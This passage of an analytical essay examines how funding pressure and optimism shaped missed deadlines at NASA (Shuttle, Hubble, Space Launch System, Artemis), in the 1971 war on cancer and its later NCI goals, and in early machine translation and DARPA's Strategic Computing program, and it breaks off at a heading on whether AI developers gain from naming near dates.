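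NASA's promises for the Shuttle kept causing trouble after the program was funded. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, reported that one early plan had called for a mission every week, and that in 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. The commissioners thought even that was overambitious, and found that trying to reach it had strained the supply of spare parts and crew training. By then expectations had fallen a long way. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *NASA 1988 Budget and Program* (1987), the Shuttle was to have "realized its promise" in 1986 by matching or beating the nine flights of 1985. The Columbia board, which investigated the loss of a second crew in 2003, wrote that the Shuttle had few of the capabilities NASA had originally promised and did not recoup its costs.

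The Shuttle was also late, though not unusually so. The economists budgeted for it to enter service in 1979, and NASA finished the test flights in mid-1982, a schedule ratio of about 1.4.

### Optimism inside NASA

*NASA's Challenges to Meeting Cost, Schedule, and Performance Goals* (2012), by the agency's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, examines why NASA projects so often run late. It draws on interviews with 85 people, including current and former administrators, project managers and outsiders. The auditors named a "culture of optimism" as the first of four causes. They thought NASA needed this attitude to attempt such projects, but that it also led managers to overestimate what they could overcome within a given budget. All the project managers they interviewed called their projects successful, regardless of the cost or the delay. The auditors also read the plans for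 seven projects, none of which had any measure of success for cost or schedule.

Many managers on the Curiosity rover project had just landed two smaller rovers on Mars. Program officials told auditors that this success led senior managers to accept overly optimistic estimates and give less weight to independent assessments that Curiosity would need more time and money. The rover missed its 2009 launch window. Good opportunities to fly to Mars come only every 26 months, so it launched in 2011, and the delay contributed heavily to a $900 million cost increase.

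Many managers also told the auditors about what people at NASA call the "Hubble Psychology", in which their colleagues expect more money when a project overruns and scientific success to make everyone forget the overrun. In 1977 NASA expected to finish the Hubble Space Telescope in 1983 for $200 million. The agency finished it two years late for about $1.2 billion and launched it in 1990 with a flaw that astronauts had to repair. People now regard it as a national treasure, and few remember what it cost.

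This is more than optimism, because someone who expects to be rescued has less reason to ask for enough time and money at the start, and good reason to ask for too little if a realistic figure might stop the project. The interviews don't establish how many managers think this way about their own estimates, but they show that missing a date has very few consequences for the people who set it, much as in the fusion program of the 1970s.

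Nearly three quarters of the interviewees called unstable funding, with money arriving late or in the wrong amounts, one of the biggest challenges. NASA had received its annual appropriation on time only seven times since 1959. Managers naturally prefer to blame funding rather than a bad estimate. The auditors accepted that unstable funding mattered but asked NASA to work out how much delay it causes. They also found that NASA creates some of the instability. When a famous project overruns, the agency often takes money from smaller ones, so an optimistic estimate for one spacecraft can delay several others.

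The auditors gave technical difficulty as another cause, and the NASA Office of Inspector General repeated in testimony some years later that the agency has historically underestimated the effort needed to develop new technology. If NASA has done so for decades, the difficulty of any one project is no longer much of a surprise. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2004 that the budgets of 72 projects grew by 61 percent in total between 1977 and 2000.

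### What the schedule data show

Each year, GAO reviews NASA's major projects, those that cost more than $250 million. In the latest review, *NASA* (2026), 18 projects in development were a combined 14 years behind schedule and $4.7 billion over budget. The average delay was about nine months, which is short compared with the delays in fusion or the artificial heart.

Delays varied widely around the average. An experimental quiet supersonic aircraft and a radar satellite built with India accounted for 6.5 of the 14 years of delay, and the Orion crew capsule for another three. A probe that studies the edge of the solar system launched three months early. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that most of the major projects completed since 2009 had avoided significant cost overruns, while three of 53 accounted for almost half of the total overrun.

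The figures also understate how far projects slip from the dates used to win support for them. GAO measures delay from a baseline that NASA sets after the preliminary design, when engineers already know much about the project. By that measure, Orion was three years late when it first carried astronauts in April 2026, but NASA had awarded the contract for it in 2006. The Australian figures for transport costs had the same weakness.

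Total delays and overruns can fall without any improvement in estimates, because finished projects drop out of the review. Research Professional News' *Cost overruns and delays reach worst levels in more than a decade* reported on an earlier review that found 28 years of delay and about $12 billion of overruns. Orion's departure alone will remove about $3.5 billion in overruns from the next review.

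A few large projects cause most of the trouble, which fits Flyvbjerg's suggestion that political pressure distorts estimates most where the stakes are high. It fits just as well with large, novel spacecraft being hard to build. GAO's data can't separate the two explanations, because NASA's most political projects are also among its most difficult.

### The Space Launch System and the return to the moon

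Congress set the best-known deadline that NASA has missed in recent years. A 2010 law told the agency to build the Space Launch System, a giant rocket for flights beyond Earth orbit, with the goal of having its core elements working by the end of 2016. The rocket first flew in November 2022, so it took about 1.9 times as long as planned. Congress had also written a date for a fusion reactor into law, but it did not provide enough money to meet that date. It often gave the rocket more than the White House had requested, so lack of money is a poor explanation for the delay.

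Later versions of the rocket also had large cost increases and delays, according to an Inspector General's memo on hardware that NASA has since canceled (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). An adapter for connecting the rocket's planned new upper stage to the Orion capsule was on track to cost nearly half a billion dollars.

The rocket and the Orion capsule are now part of Artemis, the program to return astronauts to the moon. In 2019 the White House set a landing date of 2024, four years earlier than NASA had been planning. IFLScience's *Artemis III has already been pushed back to late 2027* reports that the date then moved to 2025, 2026 and mid-2027. In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, dropped the 2027 landing. Scientific American's *NASA scraps 2027 Artemis III moon landing in favor of 2028 mission* reported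 that Artemis III would test equipment in orbit instead, with two landings to follow. The target is therefore back to 2028, as it was before the White House intervened, which suggests that the missed dates had more to do with politicians shortening the schedule than with engineers misjudging it.

According to IFLScience, internal documents from SpaceX, which is building one of the two possible landers, had already leaked in November 2025. They gave September 2028 as the earliest date for a landing, when the official date was still 2027. NASA and SpaceX are different organizations, so the leak does not prove that anyone gave a date they disbelieved. But NASA depended on SpaceX for the lander, and GAO had also publicly suggested 2028, so NASA had good reason to doubt 2027 before it said so.

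The landing date also plays a part in NASA's requests for money. *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026) describes Isaacman answering questions from House appropriators in April about a budget request that included $2.8 billion for the landers but would cut NASA's total budget by 23 percent. If the 2028 date is helping to win funding, it is protecting Artemis within a shrinking budget rather than enlarging the agency. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the money is enough, because NASA, according to GAO, has not taken steps to estimate the full cost of the Artemis III mission. The fusion planners of 1976 at least estimated the cost of meeting each of their dates.

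As of late 2026, NASA's official goal is a Moon landing by the end of 2028. In September, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reported that the orbital test was about three months behind. Isaacman had told employees that it could fly in the summer of 2027, which would preserve both landing attempts in 2028, but he called that the "best-case scenario". Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026) reported that Isaacman acknowledged a range of challenges in an update on 23 October. The same day, NASA published *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (Beckinger, 2026), and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that the agency would wait for test results before choosing between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers.

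The landers remain the main risk. GAO reported in July that key demonstrations, including one of moving propellant between spacecraft, were more than a year late. Even a landing on the last day of 2028 would give a schedule ratio of 1.7, counting from the 2019 promise.

### Why Apollo was on time

In a May 1961 speech, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade, and to fund the effort. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline. NASA succeeded even though Kennedy had set an ambitious date while seeking funds, the same circumstances that produced many missed deadlines.

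Smaller budgets were clearly part of the reason later NASA programs missed their deadlines. NASA received 4.4 percent of the federal budget in 1966, compared with about 0.5 percent in 2012. This supports the argument by defenders of fusion that projects can meet their deadlines if they get the funding. But the Space Launch System and the National Ignition Facility had steady funding and were still years late, so money can't be the whole explanation.

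Apollo's promise was also easier to keep. Kennedy set a date for a single landing and did not promise that it would be cheap, so NASA could spend more whenever it fell behind. Heavy spending also let it build and test many parts at the same time. The Shuttle's managers had a limit of a billion dollars a year and had to deliver low costs for decades, so there was little they could give up to go faster. Clarence Dennis also noted that most of the basic science Apollo needed already existed.

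One successful program is a weak basis for a forecast, especially when people remember it because it succeeded. The Soviet Union also tried to land a cosmonaut on the moon in the 1960s but never did.

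## Cancer research

By December 1969, five months after the moon landing, campaigners were urging President Nixon to mount a similar effort against cancer. Congress had created the National Cancer Institute (NCI) in 1937, but its budget growth had slowed by the late 1960s. The campaign led to the National Cancer Act of 1971 and several years of rapidly rising budgets. Many people remember the campaign for a promise to cure cancer by 1976. The NCI's leaders later set goals for 2000 and 2015, and missed both.

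### The campaign for more money

In *Cancer Crusade*, Rettig (1977) traced the campaign to Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research for years. She admired a 1968 book in which the physician Solomon Garb argued that the government should pursue a cure for cancer the way it had pursued spaceflight. Lasker arranged for Garb to testify for the NCI's budget alongside Sidney Farber, a Boston cancer specialist and past president of the American Cancer Society. In 1969 the three formed a committee with Emerson Foote, who knew the advertising business, and Luke Quinn, Lasker's lobbyist in Washington.

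On 9 December the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer (1969) ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". Lasker paid for it, according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. Quinn, who wrote the text, quoted Farber as saying "We are so close to a cure for cancer" and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. Quinn suggested trying to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday, in 1976. Readers could send Nixon a coupon from the advertisement asking for more cancer research money in the 1971 budget.

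Few examples of overpromising put a near date and a request for money so close together. But Quinn's wording was careful, because the line about 1976 was a question and the quotation from Farber included no year. The advertisement also included good evidence against its headline, namely that drugs could cure four of about 200 types of cancer.

Farber had reasons to be hopeful. Before chemotherapy, children with acute leukemia typically lived about four months, and by the 1970s many clinics had extended that to three years. But leukemia is a cancer of the blood, which drugs can reach easily. Almost 90 percent of human cancers are carcinomas, which start in the sheets of cells that cover the body and line its organs, and surgery was still the main treatment for most of them. Farber may have sincerely expected drugs to work on the common cancers as they had on the rare ones.

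### Where the 1976 date came from

| Who and when | Setting | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer experts, years before 1969 | Testimony, as Senator Ralph Yarborough recalled it | $1 billion a year would reveal the cause and cure in a decade |
| Luke Quinn, December 1969 | Advertisement | Why not try to conquer cancer by 1976? |
| House and Senate, summer 1970 | Resolution | Conquest of cancer by 1976 |
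| Yarborough's panel, December 1970 | Report to the Senate | "At the earliest possible time" |
| Sidney Farber, March 1971 | Senate testimony | "Vast inroads" in a relatively short time |

Congress was the only body to adopt 1976 as a formal goal. Its resolution called the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976" and said that Congress should appropriate the necessary funds. Representative John Rooney, one of the most feared budget cutters in the House, introduced it at the request of Quinn, the lobbyist who also put the date in the advertisement. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Rettig found no scientist or official who called the idea preposterous. They could all benefit from the date without having to answer for it.

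The scientists who spoke for the campaign in 1971 sounded very optimistic but avoided naming a year. Retro Report has a television clip from that February in which Joseph Burchenal, a member of Yarborough's panel, said the situation had never been "quite so ready to pop".

Later writers often credited Nixon with the 1976 date. Gina Kolata wrote in *Advances Elusive in the Long Drive to Cure Cancer* (New York Times, 2009) that Nixon had announced that cancer would be cured by 1976. But Nixon's *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971) gave no year and warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration", words the Surgeon General had used in Senate testimony two months earlier. Rehemtulla (2009), in *The War on Cancer Rages On*, attributed the 1976 goal to the United States government, which is closer to the truth because of the resolution.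 Even the phrase "war on cancer" came from reporters and public debate, according to *Cancer Research and The $90 Billion Metaphor* (2020).

### The panel and its critics

Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for health, set up a panel of consultants in 1970 at Lasker's suggestion. Lasker helped choose the members, who included Farber, Garb, Foote and enough other allies to make the outcome fairly certain. The panel also included Joshua Lederberg, who had told Congress in 1965 that cancer research lacked the basic science for a crash program.

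The panel recommended a new cancer agency independent of the National Institutes of Health, a national plan, and a budget of $800 million to $1 billion by fiscal 1976. It agreed on these recommendations in early October 1970 but did not finish its review of the science until November. Rettig wrote that the budget was a matter of "choosing the appropriate set of round numbers". The review listed many promising areas and many gaps in knowledge, but gave little evidence that a breakthrough was near.

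Benno Schmidt, the investor who chaired the panel, recalled in 1995 that scientists had not understood what cancer was and needed basic research before they could hope to cure it. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* adds that the panelists knew this at the time, although the rhetoric around the campaign suggested otherwise. If so, the campaign expressed more hope than the panelists had. But the evidence is a recollection from 24 years later, published by a cancer center whose hospital board Schmidt once chaired.

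Many scientists opposed the plan, though mostly because it called for a separate agency. Robert Marston, director of the National Institutes of Health, was one of the few to challenge the comparison with the moon landing directly. A senator asked whether an effort on that scale, begun ten years earlier, would have conquered cancer. Marston answered "absolutely no", explaining that officials would have put the money into the wrong areas. Salvador Luria, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a House subcommittee that hopes of a cure in three to five years were "a self-delusion". George Nichols, who directed a cancer research institute in Boston, said that scientists knew as little about the ultimate causes of cancer as they had 50 years before.

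Nobody in the Senate hearings seriously disputed the claim that cancer research was ready for a big push, although Rettig reported that many knowledgeable scientists privately doubted it. The critics also wanted more money for medical research, and the association of medical colleges endorsed the panel's budget while attacking its proposed agency. As with fusion, the people who knew enough to contradict the promise also expected to benefit from it.

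Two witnesses opposed the separate agency against their own interests, so their testimony deserves more weight. Howard Hiatt, who ran the cancer division of a Harvard teaching hospital, said the agency would help his division in the short term. Frederick Philips of Sloan-Kettering had received NCI funding for his research for years.

Lederberg withdrew his support for the agency in March 1971, and another panel member, Henry Kaplan, later publicly disagreed with it. The final act kept the NCI within the National Institutes of Health but let the institute send its budget request directly to the White House.

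### What happened to the budget

| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | | $233m |
| 1972 | $420m | $379m |
| 1973 | $530m | $492m |
| 1974 | $640m | $527m |
| 1975 | $804m | $692m |
| 1976 | $899m | $762m |
| 1977 | $1,074m | $815m |

*National Cancer Institute, in dollars of the time.*

The NCI's appropriation grew to three and a half times its 1971 level in six years, more than doubling after inflation. Congress provided 84 percent of what it had authorized, while the fusion program received 29 percent of what its 1976 reference plan required. The NCI's 1976 appropriation was only 5 percent below the lower end of the panel's recommendation, so a shortage of money is a weak explanation for missing the bicentennial deadline.

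The experts Yarborough remembered had asked for a billion dollars a year. The NCI did not receive that much until about 1980, when inflation had more than halved its value, so their forecast went untested for a long time. By fiscal 2003 the budget was nearly $4.7 billion, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, or more than $900 million in 1969 dollars. That was close to the amount they wanted, but no general cure followed in the next decade.

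### Halving cancer deaths by 2000

In the mid-1980s, the NCI set a goal of halving the cancer death rate from its 1980 level by 2000. This was much easier to check than "conquest". The plan relied on less smoking, better diets, more screening and wider use of the best existing treatments.

In 1986 John Bailar, a biostatistician who had spent much of his career at the National Cancer Institute, and Elaine Smith argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the best single measure of progress was the death rate from all cancers, adjusted for the aging of the population. This rate had risen by nearly 9 percent between 1962 and 1982, and they concluded that the country was losing the war against cancer. They wanted to shift the emphasis of research from treatment to prevention.

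Bailar and Smith preferred death rates to survival rates because survival rates can improve without anyone living longer. Suppose a woman will die of cancer at 70. If doctors find the tumor when she is 67, she counts as dying within five years of diagnosis. If screening finds it when she is 64 and the treatment does nothing, she counts as a five-year survivor.

Defenders of the NCI replied that deaths reflect treatments given years earlier, and that the overall rate hid large gains among younger patients. They were partly right. The death rate peaked in 1991 and has fallen ever since, mainly because fewer people smoke, doctors find some cancers earlier and treatments have improved. But the decline began too late to meet the goal. The rate was about 208 deaths per 100,000 people in 1980 and about 200 in 2000, a fall of 4 percent instead of the intended 50.

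In 2023 the rate was about 142, a third below its peak but still above the target of 104. If it continues to fall by about 1.5 percent a year, it will reach the target in the mid-2040s. The NCI had allowed about 15 years, so the goal would take about four times as long as planned.

### Ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015

Andrew von Eschenbach, who became the NCI's director in 2002, set a far more ambitious goal in February 2003, when he told the institute's advisory board that he intended "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). Months later, officials were still developing strategies to achieve it and expected to present them over the next year, according to CancerNetwork's *NCI Aiming to Meet Goal of Eliminating Suffering and Death From Cancer*.

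Von Eschenbach argued that knowledge about cancer was growing exponentially, so the slow progress of the 20th century was a poor guide to the future. The argument assumes that knowledge turns into treatments at the same pace, and no particular year follows from it. Drug trials still take years, and a tumor can become resistant to a drug that works at first.

Cancer professionals' response to the goal was mixed. *AACR Thanks NCI For Funds, Provides Platform For Von Eschenbach's 2015 Goal* (The Cancer Letter, 2003) reported that the American Association for Cancer Research gave the goal a sympathetic platform at its 2003 meeting and thanked von Eschenbach there for a $2 million subsidy. The subsidy makes the association's support weak evidence that the goal was sound. In 2005 the directors of cancer centers challenged the goal's scientific basis in a discussion that sources called "very blunt,"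 according to *Scientists, Advocates Voice Objections To Von Eschenbach's Conflicts, 2015 Goal* (Goldberg, 2005). Their criticism is more credible because their centers depend heavily on NCI money, which gave them reason to stay on good terms with von Eschenbach.

About 557,000 Americans died of cancer in 2003, and about 596,000 in 2015. The population grew and aged over that period, and the age-adjusted death rate fell by about 17 percent, which was real progress but far short of the goal.

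In *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (MedPage Today, 2016), von Eschenbach called the statement the biggest mistake of his life. He blamed the way he had presented the goal but still thought the idea was right. He had left government years earlier and no longer needed to defend the goal to win a budget, which suggests that he had believed in it. If he had hoped the goal would attract money, it failed. The NCI's budget stayed at around $4.8 billion for several years after 2004, which was a cut after inflation.

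### Did the promises buy good research?

The NCI spent about 85 percent of the new money from the 1971 act on basic research. By the early 1980s, the NCI received 23 percent of the National Institutes of Health's budget but funded 53 percent of American research in molecular biology. In a statement published by the Cancer History Project, Frank Rauscher, who ran the NCI from 1972 to 1976, credited the act with helping scientists identify oncogenes, genes that can make a cell cancerous. Rauscher was defending his own record, but oncogenes are undoubtedly important. This kind of work led to drugs such as Gleevec and Herceptin, which target specific molecular faults in cancer cells.

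Setting a near date implied that scientists already knew enough and only had to apply it. The money did so much good partly because the NCI did not act on that assumption. The scientists who had opposed the separate agency also pressed the NCI to keep funding researchers' own ideas, and the share of such grants rose between 1972 and 1974. The artificial heart program acted more literally on its own promise, buying hardware before anyone understood how blood reacts to plastic.

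The Virus Cancer Program, which aimed to develop vaccines against cancer, was closer to the crash program that the campaigners had imagined. In 1974 a committee led by the biologist Norman Zinder found that scientists knew too little about how viruses might cause cancer for vaccines to be a sensible goal. The committee also concluded that the program's managers had too much control over who received contracts, and that open competition would have accomplished much more with the same money.

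Critics also objected that the promise of a cure drew attention away from prevention. Brickley's *The 21st Century War on Cancer* described the microbiologist John Cairns as a leading early critic who thought the program put too much hope in treatment and too little effort into studying what causes cancer in populations. *The war on cancer*, a 1996 commentary in the *Lancet*, criticized an "obsession" with curing advanced disease. The head of the NCI's research on cancer-causing chemicals resigned in 1976, saying his program was badly understaffed. The neglect of prevention is the most serious criticism of the campaign, because the decline in smoking accounts for much of the later fall in cancer deaths.

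The effect on other medical research is harder to judge. Between 1971 and 1976 the NCI's share of the National Institutes of Health's research budget rose from 20 to 35 percent. Funding for the institute most closely identified with basic biology rose by only 17 percent, while prices rose by about 40 percent. Campaigners had promised that cancer money would not come at the expense of other fields. Yet funding for all the other institutes together rose by about 51 percent, so it grew even after inflation. Nobody knows what they would have received without the campaign.

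Even if the campaign paid for good research, the false 1976 deadline may have done little to secure the money. Nixon asked for an extra $100 million in January 1971 without promising a cure by any year. He had other strong reasons to fund cancer research. Cancer was the disease Americans feared most, and Senator Edward Kennedy, whom many expected to run against him in 1972, had taken up the cause.

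The NCI suffered no obvious penalty for missing the date. Congress gave it more money in 1977 than in 1976, and by 2009 it had spent $105 billion since the campaign began. Kolata reported that President Obama was then promising a cure "in our time" and a large temporary increase in federal cancer funding. Cancer is unusual in this respect because it is many diseases, so a promise to cure it has no single test, unlike a promise to build a fusion reactor that breaks even. Some AI company leaders' promises to cure disease in general have no single test either. By the 1990s doctors could cure most children with acute lymphocytic leukemia and most men with testicular cancer, so the NCI could always point to a real success when it asked for more money.

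## Machine translation and early AI programs

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English while scientists and American government officials watched. The operator, who knew no Russian, punched each sentence onto a card, and a printer produced the English a few seconds later. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the demonstration, predicted that machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages "five, perhaps three years hence". The field was making forecasts with dates attached before the term "artificial intelligence" was in use.

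In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), Dostert cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk. But IBM also had a commercial interest, and according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Cuthbert Hurd, who ran IBM's side of the project, promised a special translating machine within three to five years. In a front-page New York Times article, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (1954), Plumb wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

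### How 250 words and six rules translated Russian

The computer's dictionary had only 250 entries, some for whole words and some for stems or endings. Each entry gave at most two English translations, and the linguists attached number codes that determined which one the computer picked. For example, the Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of". The entry for *nauka* ("science") carried a code that made the computer choose "of" when *o* came next, so it printed "science of". The method worked only if a linguist had already coded the neighboring word for that purpose.

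None of the sentences in the 1954 demonstration was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, concluded that the demonstration was genuine because the program ran and could have handled more chemistry sentences with the same patterns. But the linguists had written the codes for the non-chemistry sentences just for the occasion. Dostert thought about 100 rules might be enough for scientific writing in general. When Georgetown later set up a full project, its researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned the approach.

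Dostert wanted to attract money for research, and Hutchins thinks this was probably a much more important aim than testing the method. Dostert was a friend of Allen Dulles, who ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and the agency became Georgetown's main funder. Hutchins calls the funding an immediate result of the demonstration. However, the first Georgetown grant listed in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), a government-commissioned review, dates from June 1956, when the three-year version of the forecast had about six months left.

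Still, the forecast was probably sincere. Dostert had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and come away convinced. In 1955 he made very optimistic claims about the experiment in a paper for other researchers, who were harder to impress than officials. Those researchers thought the publicity was premature and disliked seeing an incomplete system announced in newspapers. Several of them benefited anyway, because the demonstration made the whole field look worth funding.

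### The ALPAC report

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for most of the American research that followed. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, published in November 1966, put government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996) argued in *ALPAC* that $12 million to $13 million was more accurate, because much of the Air Force's share had probably paid for computer equipment.

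The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of any. Readers of unedited computer translations of Russian physics papers were 21 percent slower and understood 29 percent less than readers of human translations. The Air Force's system, with human editors, cost $36 per thousand Russian words, more than the $33 that outside translators charged.

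ALPAC also doubted that the government needed machine translation. One federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee found no intelligence organization asking for more money for human translation. Advocates had therefore exaggerated the technology's benefit as well as how soon it would be ready.

To show how little the field had advanced, the committee printed recent translations beside sentences from the 1954 system and noted that the old ones were easier to read. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objected that the comparison was unfair, since the 1954 program handled only sentences that suited it, while the newer systems worked on unprepared text. He is right, but for the same reason the 1954 sentences were poor evidence that general translation was near.

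The committee was unusually well placed to judge machine translation, since two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on it and become disillusioned. But the critics also had something to gain. Other members were linguists, and the committee wanted the NSF to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. This was more than the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year.

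Whether Dostert's forecast failed depends partly on what counts as translation. By 1963 Georgetown had installed working systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European nuclear research center in Italy. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found that 16 to 20 Oak Ridge scientists used the service regularly and were satisfied with unedited output, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". If Dostert meant rough translation for specialists, it took about nine years instead of five, a schedule ratio of 1.8. If he meant good translation that needed no editing, the ratio is at least 10, because Hutchins wrote half a century after the forecast that computers could do this only in narrow fields such as weather reports.

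### What happened to the money

Hutchins credits the ALPAC report with ending substantial American funding for machine translation for about 20 years. Researchers came to keep quiet about their interest in the subject. But Nelson wrote that the agencies had already been reducing their spending for four or five years. The figures in the report's appendix support this only in part. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then jumped to $2 million in 1964. The NSF's new grants more than doubled between 1961 and 1964.

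Projects at the University of Washington, the University of Michigan and Harvard had all ended by 1964. Others continued after the report, including one at Wayne State University that lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, announced a ten-year program to create machine intelligence. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) use internal papers and interviews to describe how the program acquired its goals. DARPA commissioned the history but stopped paying for it before it was finished, and the historians never got all the records they wanted.

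Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better microchips, computer designs and AI software and see what became possible. He thought asking for specific uses in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, accepted this in principle but could not sell an open-ended plan to Congress. Cooper had directed a NASA center, and Kahn's colleagues thought he was imposing the method of the Apollo program, in which managers pick a goal and schedule the steps towards it. They objected that Apollo's engineers had known what their destination was.

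Cooper told Kahn to add clear military uses. Kahn's draft of May 1983 promised a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned underwater vehicle. It also named the Soviet Union instead of Japan as the rival that made the program necessary. Some of the technical goals now had dates:

| Technology | 1983 | Goal for 1986 | Goal for 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing, operations per second | 10–50 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
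| Logic machines, inferences per second | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Machines for the AI language LISP, instructions per second | 5 million | 50 million | none |

The goals for the machines' abilities were much vaguer about time. For instance, the draft promised that computers would understand 10,000 spoken words in an office and 500 in a noisy cockpit, but gave no year.

Kahn's draft showed the program as a pyramid, with microelectronics near the bottom and broad goals at the top, and as a timeline of milestones. Roland and Shiman write that computer scientists could embrace the pyramid while Congress "could fasten on the timeline and see what it wanted to see", and they thought the two diagrams implied incompatible ways of running the program. Cooper still found the plan too academic. In September, while Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper had the computer scientist Lynn Conway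 reshape it.

DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. Its three applications were a self-driving vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. According to *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they were meant to appeal to the Army, the Air Force and the Navy respectively. The Good Science Project, which studies how research gets funded, says that the engineer Clinton Kelly helped choose applications that would interest the services and that Kahn's technology seemed likely to make possible.

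The disagreement between Kahn and Cooper is unusually clear evidence that the search for funding produced the promises. Kahn, who understood the research, argued against tying it to predicted uses, but Cooper, his director, insisted because Congress would not otherwise fund it. In the fusion program, by contrast, historians have to infer from budgets and hearings why officials named a year. The disagreement is weaker evidence of strategic misrepresentation, because Kahn supplied ambitious performance figures himself and Cooper may well have believed that researchers work better towards a fixed goal. The pressure to name uses came from inside the agency, in anticipation of what legislators would want.

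DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman concluded that the program produced some remarkable technical successes but never the machine intelligence it was supposed to create. Neither the self-driving vehicle nor the pilot's associate succeeded. The program's managers kept only the strong parts, renamed the effort "high performance computing" and replaced the old goal with a new set of "grand challenges". Lack of money explains little of the failure. Spending was probably somewhat below the original plan, in which costs were to peak around 1990, but the shortfall was much smaller than the one in fusion.

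### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's government had begun its own ten-year program, the Fifth Generation project, in 1982. It aimed to build computers that could reason by logic and converse with their users. By the time it ended in 1992, its researchers had built working parallel computers, which use many processors at once, but few people outside the project adopted them. The two programs had similar goals and results.

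The Japanese project also helped American researchers get money. Roland and Shiman list it among the reasons Strategic Computing won support, because officials feared that the United States would lose its lead in computing. American work on machine translation had similarly helped Soviet researchers. Dimitrij Panov, a Soviet research director, visited IBM in 1954, and his survey of the prospects later that year prompted the KGB to support Soviet research. A funder who hears a foreign rival's ambitious forecast may pay for a competing program without checking whether the forecast is sound.

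### Predictions without a request for money

Some early forecasts were just as bold even though nobody was visibly asking for funds. In a 1965 book on automation and management, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. More than 60 years later they still cannot, so the schedule ratio is already above 3. Optimism about the technology probably explains his forecast better than a need for funding. AI research at his university did rely on defense money, but the book was not a proposal to a funder, and a professor with a secure reputation had little need to name a year.

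Earl Ubell, a New York Herald Tribune reporter at the 1954 demonstration, went further than the scientists. He told readers that a computer would eventually work out the right meanings of "taxied" and "apron" in a sentence about a woman and her plane. No other newspaper carried the prediction, and Hutchins suspects it was Ubell's own.

Forecasts like these make it harder to blame the pursuit of funding for every overly early prediction in AI, including those that company leaders make today. Simon's error shows that leading researchers could be decades too optimistic even when no grant depended on their forecasts. The pressure to win support could still make the problem worse by turning a general hope into a commitment with milestones, as it did at DARPA.

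### Who paid for the missed dates

The funding cuts did little harm to the people who had made the promises. Dostert's five-year deadline passed in January 1959. The ALPAC report's appendix lists about $1.7 million in CIA and NSF grants to Georgetown, about $1.3 million of which arrived after that date. The money had stopped by 1963, three years before the report came out. IBM did not visibly suffer either, and one of its researchers developed the translation system that the Air Force was using when ALPAC investigated.

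Cooper left DARPA in July 1985 and Kahn in September, before the 1986 goals came due. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut its spending on AI sharply. The cuts affected researchers who had not written the plan, some of whom had probably shared Kahn's doubts about promising particular machines in advance.

The eventual loss of trust is a weak deterrent to exaggeration, because someone who exaggerates can win a grant now, while the loss comes several years later and is shared by everyone in the field, including cautious researchers. One cautious researcher was Victor Yngve, who led the translation research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had told ALPAC that it was "anybody's guess" how soon scientists would acquire the basic knowledge they needed.

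Some people who stayed in the field were no more careful after the cuts. After the report appeared, Nelson interviewed Ross Macdonald, who directed Georgetown's machine translation project. Macdonald admitted that exaggerated claims had turned many people against machine translation, then predicted that it would be freely usable within four to five years, and perhaps sooner.

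## Whether AI developers gain from naming near dates

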